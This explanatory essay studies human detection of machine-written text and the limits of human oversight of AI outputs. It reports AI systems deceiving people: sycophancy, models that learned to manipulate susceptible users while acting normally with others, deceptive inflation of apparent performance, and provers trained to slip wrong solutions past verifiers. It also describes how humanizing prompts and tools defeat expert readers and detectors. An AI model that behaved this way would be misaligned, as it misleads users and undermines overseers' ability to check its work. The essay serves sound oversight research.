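Using chatbots often is not enough to make someone good at spotting machine-written text. One of the four poor readers used them every day, though not for writing. Among the Czech participants, Milička and colleagues found no link between accuracy and how often people used language models. Someone who asks a chatbot for facts or code has little reason to study its prose, whereas an editor reads it word by word. Editors may also have been more sensitive to style to begin with.

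Russell and colleagues gave their readers no training and did not tell them which articles they had misjudged. But the readers had probably had something like feedback at work. An editor who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows that a machine wrote it, and can compare it with drafts that clients wrote themselves. Labelled examples like these were enough for the people in the Dawel face study, who improved without guessing first. The Russell study did not measure what its readers had seen before, so this explanation is a conjecture.

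Researchers who work on language models are likely to have seen even more labelled text. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) had 19 such people judge texts in their native languages. Six were undergraduates with one or two years of research on detecting machine-written text. For some of the tests, the annotators saw labelled examples before they started. They averaged 87.6% accuracy across 16 datasets in nine languages.

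That average was measured under favourable conditions, because most of the tests showed a human text next to a machine text, which seems to be easier than judging one text alone. Many datasets also had a single annotator. Accuracy ranged from 100% on Russian news to 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% on tweets in Arabic dialects. For tweets in the Levantine dialect, the annotator judged 15% of GPT-4o's tweets to be machine-written, and 31% of the real ones. Even an experienced reader can mistake signs of human writing for signs of machine writing, and the reverse, when the kind of text is unfamiliar.

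Knowing the subject does not seem to be enough to spot machine-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (a 2026 systematic review) describes an experiment in which university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-generated academic excerpts and 64% of human ones, a sensitivity (d') of about 0.5. The review also covers a very small study in which professional running coaches often could not tell whether an expert or a machine had written a training plan.

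Most readers never find out who wrote what they read. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 critical reviews of bestselling books on Amazon. In 4.4% of them, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic writing, which confuses who wrote a book with how good it is. Nobody established who had written the books, so the reviewers could not learn whether they were right.

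*Show, Don't TELL* (a 2026 paper) suggests that software could do some of the teaching. It presents a detector that explains its verdicts, and users might learn from the explanations to recognise AI text themselves. The paper does not yet show that they do. The detector can also be wrong, so people would learn its mistakes too.

### When the generator changes

Skill at spotting one model's writing often carries over to another's, but not for everyone. Most of the expert readers in the Russell study did as well with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as with GPT-4o, including three who had never used Claude. Reader 2, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, had not used Claude either and did not know which words were common in its writing. This reader caught 80% of the AI-written texts, down from 97% with GPT-4o, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written ones, up from none.

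The next new model, o1-pro, caused a much larger failure. Reader 3 had just reached the 90% needed to qualify and then did very well on two more batches, but caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles. The model used contractions and colloquial language, which Reader 3 took as signs of a human author. The other four readers were hardly affected, so the majority vote missed only one article. A publisher who relied on Reader 3 alone would have approved most of o1-pro's articles, with no warning from earlier results.

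More capable models sometimes write text that is easier to detect. In the Wang study, one annotator judged Italian news from three generators and scored 100% with GPT-4o and 99.7% with a very large Llama model, but only 88% with Anita, a much smaller Llama model adapted to Italian. Adapting a model to a particular language or kind of writing may do more to make its text hard to detect than making the model larger.

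These generators all date from 2024 or earlier, and many others have appeared since. The Czech study measured learning within one session and with one model, so it doesn't show how long the skill lasts or whether it transfers to text from other models. Most of the face courses didn't test transfer to other generators either, because they trained and tested people only on StyleGAN images.

### Writers and tools that try to pass as human

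Provenance detection is also a constantly changing task, according to Fraser and colleagues, partly because new models replace old ones and partly because people alter machine text to get it past detectors.

Russell and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence, using names from the human-written versions because readers had learned to spot invented ones. The experts' majority vote was still right about every article. Their correct explanations mentioned typical AI vocabulary more often than before (88%, up from 70%), perhaps because the model reintroduced that vocabulary as it paraphrased.

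The second method is usually called humanizing. The researchers paid the five expert readers to list the clues they used, compiled these into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone who followed it. The readers' vote was again right about all 60 articles, but the readers were less confident. Reader 3 caught none of the machine-written articles, and Reader 1's false alarm rate rose from 7% to 23%.

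The experts seem to have known more than they wrote down. When the researchers used GPT-4o as a detector and gave it the same guidebook, it caught 80% of o1-pro's ordinary articles but only 3% of the humanized ones. Most of the listed clues were apparently gone or well hidden, but four of the experts still found other clues. For example, they noticed that the humanized articles used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than human writers do.

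Any material that teaches readers to spot machine-written text can also teach a model to disguise it. Wang and colleagues found that explaining the differences between human and machine text to the models in their study fully or partly removed them in more than half of the cases. Cultural nuance and natural variation in length and structure were harder to imitate. In both studies the models only followed written instructions. Training a model directly on readers' verdicts would be a harder test.

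Companies now sell humanizing as a service. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (a 2026 paper) tested a tool called Undetectable AI against two leading automatic detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, and both missed more than 96% of the rewritten texts. Pangram caught at least 90% of the humanized articles in the Russell study, although those were different texts. The newer test included no human readers, so we can't tell whether the rewritten texts would also fool experts.

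Writers may also adapt without special tools. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces about remote work and gave them all a chatbot. Twelve saw a notice warning that an AI detection tool would analyse their work, and nine did not. Another 251 people then compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the one "written by a human". These judges did not know that both writers were free to use AI. They chose the warned writer in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons.

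This is weak evidence that the warning helped people disguise machine text. Tabach's significance test (p = 0.0002) treats the comparisons as independent, although they all reuse the same 41 pieces. Some warned writers also stopped using the chatbot, so judges who called their work human were right. One of them wrote two pieces that judges picked 72% and 76% of the time. Without that writer, the overall figure falls to 52.1% across about 1,800 comparisons, which by rough arithmetic is no longer significant on the same test (p of about 0.07).

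Most people in both groups pasted in the chatbot's text with few changes, and Tabach's style measures did not distinguish the groups. But these writers had little reason to edit the text further, since the notice threatened no penalty and did not say what the detector looked for. A student worried about a grade who has read a list of typical AI phrases has a stronger motive to edit and a better idea of what to change.

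## Where the correct answer comes from when an output may be wrong

Researchers who set up a detection experiment know where each item came from, so they can label a well-disguised fake as easily as a clumsy one. Human-made items need a little more care because people post generated portraits and paste chatbot text into blogs, but researchers can avoid most of that by choosing material made before the generators existed.

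Labels for flaw detection are harder to get because someone has to check the output, and subtler flaws take more work to find. Experimenters can avoid that work by planting flaws, but an overseer mostly has to find flaws that nobody planted.

### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments that exposed faulty intuitions, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue brings back something the expert has learned. It therefore requires an environment with valid cues and a chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

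Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, although they could not at first explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found cues that were not yet in the medical literature, and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. People who try to predict the price of a single stock fail the first condition. The price would already reflect any public information that predicted it, so practice doesn't help.

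Miller and colleagues' classifier showed that synthetic faces contain valid cues, at least for a given generator. Errors in programs vary more in whether they have visible cues. A reviewer can learn to recognise a line that reads past the end of a list, because it looks much the same wherever it occurs. But a program that solves a slightly different problem from the one in the instructions may look exactly like good work.

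Kahneman and Klein call this kind of unevenness fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be skilled at judging accounts receivable but much worse at judging signs of fraud. People find it hard to tell where their own skill ends, so a code reviewer who reliably catches one type of fault could easily feel just as sure of catching other types.

The second condition depends on feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked if feedback is absent or biased, according to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). His example of a kind environment is a meteorologist's, since meteorologists soon find out whether it rained. Kahneman and Klein retell his story of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues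 without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them, and every case seemed to confirm his skill.

A training course on synthetic faces is a kind environment because learners promptly get correct labels, while social media is a wicked one because people who wonder about a portrait there seldom find out whether it was real. People can still learn provenance detection in the course and use it on social media, provided the faces are similar enough. *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (Brooker, 2019), an engineer's essay on applying Hogarth's idea of kind and wicked environments, quotes a later paper that separates the setting where people learn a skill from the one where they use it. For flaw detection, even the training course can't be kind until someone has established the correct answers.

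These conditions apply to quick, intuitive judgements. An overseer can also work through an output slowly or run it, but few overseers have time to check every step, so they still rely on intuition to decide where to look and when to stop.

### Sources of ground truth

For code, the correct answer usually comes from a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2024, contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue that a user reported with tests based on the change that resolved it. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, to catch repairs that break something else. The model receives only the issue and the old code, and its repair counts as correct if every test passes.

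Running such tests is quick and cheap once they exist, but making sure they are sound is not. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to arrive at the 500, or about ten reviews for every problem kept.

Some mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly because they can be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove them in Lean. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, expects Lean to accept a faulty proof only very rarely. The weak point is the translation of the problems into Lean. AI translated 18 of the 68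 statements, and Epoch warns that errors may remain, so a model could pass by proving a mistranslated statement.

Writing a proof in this form can be a huge amount of work. An OpenAI model solved one Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain. In the first run of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one in 15 hours for $218 and the other in 16 hours for $247, including both finding and formalising the solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs in October 2026 solved many of the benchmark's other problems. Formal checking is therefore spreading quickly in mathematics, but it offers little help with a legal summary or a research plan, because nobody knows how to state these in Lean.

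When no program can check an output, people with enough time can read it carefully. In the Wen study, readers without a time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading-comprehension questions. For research mathematics, the readers must be specialists. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not published. The organisers recruited 30 referees to grade the resulting 39 proofs at a two-day meeting, with two or three referees for each proof. If all 30 worked for both days, each proof took about a day and a half of a specialist's time. The results came out about two weeks after testing began.

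The referees also needed a rule for how serious an error was. A proof needed minor revisions if they trusted any competent mathematician to repair the error without a further review, and major revisions otherwise. So even in mathematics, whether a proof is labelled "acceptable" can depend on a judgement about what a reader could fix.

Sometimes later events reveal the answer, as when a blood test confirms a nurse's suspicion or a program crashes in use. These answers are easy to collect, but by then the error may already have harmed someone. The delay can be a day for a weather forecast and years for a business plan. Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success with short-term judgements can make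 them overconfident about long-term ones.

Some outputs have no check that everyone accepts. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had repeated the process. A label from one committee is therefore a poor guide to another's decision.

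Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for better judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and $3,000 in model credits to answer each one. Researchers who had already spent months on the same questions for the original papers then reviewed the two AI papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

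The grading took days of expert time, which is why the study covered only two papers. It also had no objective answer key. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. But some of their criticisms don't depend on taste. For example, one agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed, which doesn't follow.

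The agents also had AI reviewers. One of these, a copy of the agent's own model, never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The study gives a hit rate for the AI reviewer but no false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer is skilled at detecting flaws.

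### Answer keys that turn out to be wrong

Careful checking beforehand does not guarantee a correct answer key. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 tasks. Those make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may also have faults.

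In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never named, so correct solutions that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not mention. One description covered a single repair to a mathematics library, but the tests checked three.

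Passing these tests was not always a sign of good work either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description left out. The model had apparently learned about it from the project's release notes during training.

All of the faults that the auditors counted cause correct programs to fail, partly because the auditors left out the tasks that models pass. Tests that let wrong programs through would mostly be found among those tasks. Such tests are the greater danger for someone training overseers, because they label flawed programs as correct.

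OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later revised its opinion of that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

Mathematicians had similar trouble with FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that experts wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose. The old version had probably been marking many correct answers wrong.

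Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose that 10% of the key's answers are wrong, that a model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, and that the two never give the same wrong answer. If the model is right half the time, it will be right in only about 9% of the cases where it disagrees with the key. If it is right 90% of the time, it will be right in about 47% of them. At that point, the key is about as likely to be wrong as the model when they disagree, and someone has to check again to find out which is wrong.

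### When the person making the labels misses flaws

Few overseers train on answer keys that dozens of experts have audited. More often, a senior colleague decides whether the trainee was right, and can miss the same flaws as the trainee.

Suppose a trainee reviews 20 programs, ten correct and ten with a subtle flaw. The colleague who labels the programs catches two of the flaws and marks the other 18 programs as correct. The table shows how three trainees would score.

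| | Agreement with the labels | Judgements that are really right |
|---|---|---|
| Finds all ten flaws | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Finds the same two flaws as the colleague | 20 of 20 (100%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Approves everything | 18 of 20 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The best reviewer gets the worst score and is told eight times that a real flaw was a false alarm. A trainee who trusts the colleague would sensibly stop reporting such flaws. A trainee who learns perfectly from the labels will approve eight of the ten flawed programs, a false approval rate of 80%. Their confidence will probably rise too, because the labels now match all their judgements.

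More practice corrects this only if the colleague's misses are random. If all the flawed programs shared a feature, and the colleague overlooked four in five of them because of tiredness or haste, the trainee would see over many programs that a fifth of those with the feature were marked wrong, and none of those without it. The trainee could then learn that the feature is a warning sign, even though most of the flawed programs were labelled "correct". But if the colleague misses the eight flaws because he or she cannot recognise that kind of flaw, programs with those flaws are always labelled "correct", and the trainee could review thousands without learning anything about them.

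Someone overseeing a more capable system is likely to miss some flaws through haste and others because they can't recognise them. A second overseer would help with the first kind, and with the second if the two have different training, but not with flaws that neither can recognise.

### Errors that never come back

Outside a course, people never learn whether many of their judgements were correct, and the ones they do learn about are not a representative sample. This problem is called selective feedback. A reviewer who approves a flawed program may hear about it if something goes visibly wrong, but if nobody notices the flaw, the approval looks like a success. If the reviewer rejects a program, its author usually rewrites it, and nobody tests whether the original worked. A bank has the same problem when it turns down a loan, because it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

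Suppose a reviewer approves 100 programs, 20 of them flawed, and users notice a quarter of the flaws. The reviewer hears about five failures and seems to have been right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. If the reviewer then becomes more lenient and approves ten more flawed programs, the apparent success rate falls only to about 93%, while the true rate falls to 73%. Someone watching the apparent rate might not notice the change.

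The flaws people notice also differ from the ones they miss. Users are much more likely to report a program that crashes than one that gets a total slightly wrong, so the reviewer learns about crashes but hardly ever about wrong totals. A more capable system may make fewer conspicuous mistakes, so that a larger share of its remaining errors would go unreported. Its overseers would then get less feedback, and with fewer reported errors they would appear better at catching them.

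### What incomplete labels can still teach

People can still learn under these conditions. The nurses also had to wait for their answers, but the blood test gave a clear result for a particular infant they had watched. Researchers later turned the nurses' cues into a training programme, so new staff could start with knowledge that had taken others years to gather. Kahneman and Klein think people are generally good at finding simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and rapid feedback. A delayed answer seems to do less harm than a wrong answer or no answer.

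A small number of labels that take a lot of work to produce may also reveal a cue that is quick to use. The referees in the First Proof project found that AI systems often worked out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some proofs claimed that a crucial point followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result. A reader who knows this can go straight to the hardest step and check the cited paper, which takes much less time than refereeing the whole proof. However, the cue comes from only 39 proofs by systems available in spring 2026, and later models may not show the same pattern.

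Organisations can reduce selective feedback by thoroughly checking a random sample of approved outputs. In the example above, checking ten of the 100 approved programs would find two flaws on average, possibly including quiet errors that no user would report. But the reviewer would learn only about flaws the checkers could find, so the problem of the colleague with blind spots remains.

The form of the feedback also matters. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school later showed that his assessments had negligible value, yet he remained just as sure that he understood each new candidate. A yearly figure for the flawed programs a reviewer had approved might have as little effect. Showing the reviewer those programs with the faults marked would at least give them examples of what to look for next time.

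## How training on human approval can select for errors people miss

When a reviewer approves a flawed program, the harm may be limited to that program. But if a developer trains the model on that approval, the model becomes more likely to write similar programs, so the errors reviewers miss affect which errors later reviewers face. People learning to spot synthetic faces don't have this problem, because the generator doesn't change in response to their answers.

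### Correctness, ratings and imitated ratings

Let C be how good an output really is, H the rating that a person gives it, and R the reward model's score. If all three use the same scale,

R = C + (H − C) + (R − H)

The first bracket is the rater's mistake and the second is the reward model's. Developers want C to rise, but training makes outputs with a high R more common, whether the high score comes from C or from one of the mistakes.

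Developers can discover the reward model's mistakes fairly easily by showing the outputs to people, who will rate them lower than the reward model predicted. The raters' own mistakes are harder to discover because they raise the human ratings too. If the developers ask more people with the same blind spots, those people will also say that the model has improved.

Lang, Foote and colleagues prove a related result in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, which their co-author Scott Emmons explained to Filan, in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, a podcast episode. They consider an AI whose training has maximised how well people believe it is doing, given what they can observe. If it is not also doing the best possible job, then it must differ from an AI that is in at least one of two ways:

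- Deceptive inflation: people overestimate its work by more.
- Overjustification: people underestimate its work by less, at the cost of a worse job.

Emmons illustrates both with a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip, so his parents see him working, is overjustification. The parents correctly learn that he is cleaning, but the cleaning takes longer and he gets in the way of the television.

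The result follows because a person's estimate equals the true value, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. If an AI gets the highest possible estimate with less than the best possible work, people must be overestimating that work more, or underestimating it less, than they would the best possible work.

Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything or to know what people believe. Training works by trial and error, so if hiding the dirt earns more approval, training will tend to reinforce it. Deceptive inflation is the main danger for overseers, while Filan suggests that people who worry about an AI's mistakes might even welcome some overjustification, since it keeps them informed.

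### The same raters facing subtler errors

Suppose raters miss 20% of obvious errors and 70% of subtle ones. If 70% of a model's wrong outputs contain obvious errors and 30% contain subtle ones, the false approval rate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 70% = 35%. The table shows what happens if preference training reverses that mix.

| | Wrong outputs, obvious / subtle | Obvious errors missed | Subtle errors missed | False approval rate |
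|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 70% / 30% | 20% | 70% | 35% |
| After preference training | 30% / 70% | 20% | 70% | 55% |
| After the raters also take a course | 30% / 70% | 20% | 50% | 41% |

In the second row, the raters are as skilled as before but approve many more of the wrong outputs. After the course, they are much better at catching subtle errors but still approve more wrong outputs than at the start. To get back to the original 35%, they would have to miss only about two in five subtle errors. If the developer then trained the model on their new ratings, the mix of errors could shift again towards those they still missed.

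Sensitivity (d') would fall too. If the raters wrongly reject 20% of correct outputs in both rows, their d' drops from about 1.2 in the first to about 0.7 in the second. Because d' measures how well a person does on a particular set of items, it can fall when the items get harder. Researchers could check for this by giving the same people some of the old outputs again.

If a developer trains a model to imitate only the outputs that raters approve, a larger share of its errors might become subtle. For example, suppose raters approve 14 of 70 outputs with obvious errors and 21 of 30 with subtle ones. Subtle errors would then make up 60% of the next model's wrong outputs, and 84% after another round at the same approval rates. The ratings already contain information about the clues raters look for, so nobody has to write those clues down, as Russell and colleagues did for o1-pro.

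The numbers here are invented. Real preference training is more gradual and usually relies on a reward model, but it favours the same outputs. Wen and colleagues tested whether training has this effect on evaluators, and other researchers dispute their conclusion.

### When the right answer is within reach

The same procedure can also make a model more accurate. Suppose the model answers half of a set of problems correctly, raters approve 80% of its correct outputs, and its wrong outputs start with the same 70/30 mix. The table compares these problems with a set too hard for the model.

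| | Correct outputs | False approval rate | Share of approved outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable problems, at the start | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| After one round | 70% | 50% | 21% |
| After two rounds | 79% | 62% | 17% |
| Problems that are too hard, at the start | 0% | 35% | 100% |
| After one round | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| After two rounds | 0% | 62% | 100% |

On the solvable problems, raters catch a shrinking share of the errors, yet fewer of the approved outputs are wrong because the model makes fewer errors. So a rising false approval rate doesn't by itself mean that training has done harm. On the hard problems, raters approve more and more outputs even though none are correct.

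The improvement also depends on raters approving correct outputs more often than subtle errors. If the correct outputs were so hard to follow that raters approved only 60% of them, subtle errors would increase faster than correct outputs.

Most of a very capable system's outputs may be right, and better than last year's. The remaining errors are likely to come mainly from problems at the edge of the system's ability, where convincing wrong answers are the easiest way to earn approval.

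### What raters reward besides being right

Training can exploit raters' mistakes only if the mistakes follow a pattern, because random ones would mostly cancel out over many ratings. Several studies have found such patterns, and one of the clearest is that raters overrate confidently worded answers.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of model outputs from 1 to 5, and another to mark specific errors in the same outputs. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most and factual errors lowered it much less, so training on these ratings could penalize a model more for declining to answer than for making something up.

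Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models sound assertive or cautious, and checked a sample of the outputs themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, especially in assertive outputs. When the models sounded cautious, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than usual, although the researchers found fewer than usual. This looks more like a shift in response bias than a change in sensitivity, in which case a confident tone would make people less inclined to suspect an error. The published rates don't separate hits from false alarms, so this can't be confirmed.

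Assertive outputs also got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

Raters also let their overall opinion of an answer affect their judgement of its facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an output that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, despite instructions to judge facts independently of the request. Conversely, raters who like an answer may look less hard for errors, and a model could exploit this.

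Length and references can also make an answer seem more credible. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to favour long answers with many references, even when the references were outdated or irrelevant. One answer about bus passengers' rights was 1,551 words long, four times as long as the shortest, but the extra length did not make it more useful.

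In the last round, some questions were about things that did not exist. Google's Gemini correctly said that there was no UNESCO charter on AI education, then speculated about what had changed in it. None of the three evaluators reported this contradiction, although they belonged to the research team and knew what the study was about. Three evaluators are too few to show how common such oversights are, and the researchers did not train a model on these ratings.

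The best-studied weakness is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, such as by endorsing a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five were sycophantic, and one, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it.

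The researchers then took 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that convincingly agreed with the user with answers that corrected the user and explained why. Crowdworkers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also scored the correction higher overall, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes probably came from lack of knowledge rather than a wish to hear agreement.

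The study also shows that a reward model can fail to select a truthful answer even when one is available. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each misconception, and kept the highest-scoring one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 25% of the kept answers were sycophantic with an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth, compared with about 75% with the Claude 2 reward model. The model had therefore produced a truthful answer to about three-quarters of these misconceptions, but the reward model often scored a sycophantic one higher. Selecting with the reward model still made the answers less sycophantic than the model's ordinary output, so imperfect ratings improved correctness too.

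### Paid raters and users

Developers get ratings from paid annotators and ordinary users, and the two groups may make different mistakes. Annotators usually work under instructions and judge answers to other people's questions, while users judge answers to their own and may enjoy hearing that they were right.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website voted for one of two models' answers. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries made the choices. An AI grader, which had matched people's labels about 92% of the time, scored how agreeable each answer was. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred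 the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (users) | Community Alignment (annotators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, users did not favour agreement more than the crowdworkers did, but they favoured it much more when a user's moral claim was wrong or the stakes were high, which is when correction matters most. The comparison is imperfect because the collections contain different conversations and answers from different models. The small overall margins also include many cases where agreeing was appropriate because the user was right.

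Training on users' ratings can also teach a model to manipulate only the users who reward manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of users did so, the models learned to manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Real users may be harder to exploit, but the result suggests that a reviewer who samples ordinary conversations could miss almost all of the manipulation.

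OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

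Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage and released the update anyway. The testers seem to have noticed a real cue before they could say what was wrong, like the nurses who sensed that an infant was becoming ill. We don't know how often testers have similar doubts about harmless updates, so it is hard to say how much weight such impressions deserve. But the users' approval was weak evidence against the testers' doubts, because users are likely to approve of a sycophantic model.

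### How much sycophancy comes from preference training?

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, but few have compared the same model before and after it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The models' developers had released versions from several stages of training, including supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the preference training that followed.

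The researchers ran three tests on each model. One measured how often it abandoned a correct answer to a maths or medical question when a user objected. The other two measured agreement with users' opinions and flattery in personal advice. After supervised fine-tuning, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

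The maths and medical questions are the most relevant to flaw detection because they have correct answers. Preference training made two of the models less sycophantic on these questions (from 53.4% to 48.0% and from 50.9% to 45.1%) and one more sycophantic (from 60.5% to 63.8%). Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed effects. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and only some forms of sycophancy increased during that training.

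This is good evidence against the simple claim that preference training creates sycophancy, but preference training may still have contributed indirectly. Other language models wrote many of the supervised fine-tuning examples. Those models had been through preference training, so they could have passed on habits that raters had rewarded. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but could not trace any such influence.

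The three models also learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, so the study does not test what happens when a model trains for a long time to score highly on an imperfect one. And sycophancy is only one kind of error that raters might miss. Someone reviewing a program usually hasn't told the model what answer they expect, so the model has no opinion to agree with, but it can still make a convincing mistake.

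Using an AI to rate the answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from an AI judge, whose grading instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasis agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

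### Training models to be easier to check

Training may also be able to make errors easier to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and school maths problems with known answers.

In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model only for getting the right final answer, so human ratings couldn't distort the reward. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. So rewarding correct answers instead of human approval can still leave overseers with work they can't check.

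The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. They instructed the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds. The prover then learned to write solutions that convinced the verifier, correct ones in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role.

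Ideally, the verifier would accept all of the helpful prover's solutions (completeness) and no wrong solution from any similar prover (soundness). The verifier's training resembles the feedback training people receive in detection courses, except that the planted flaws change in response to what the verifier has learned.

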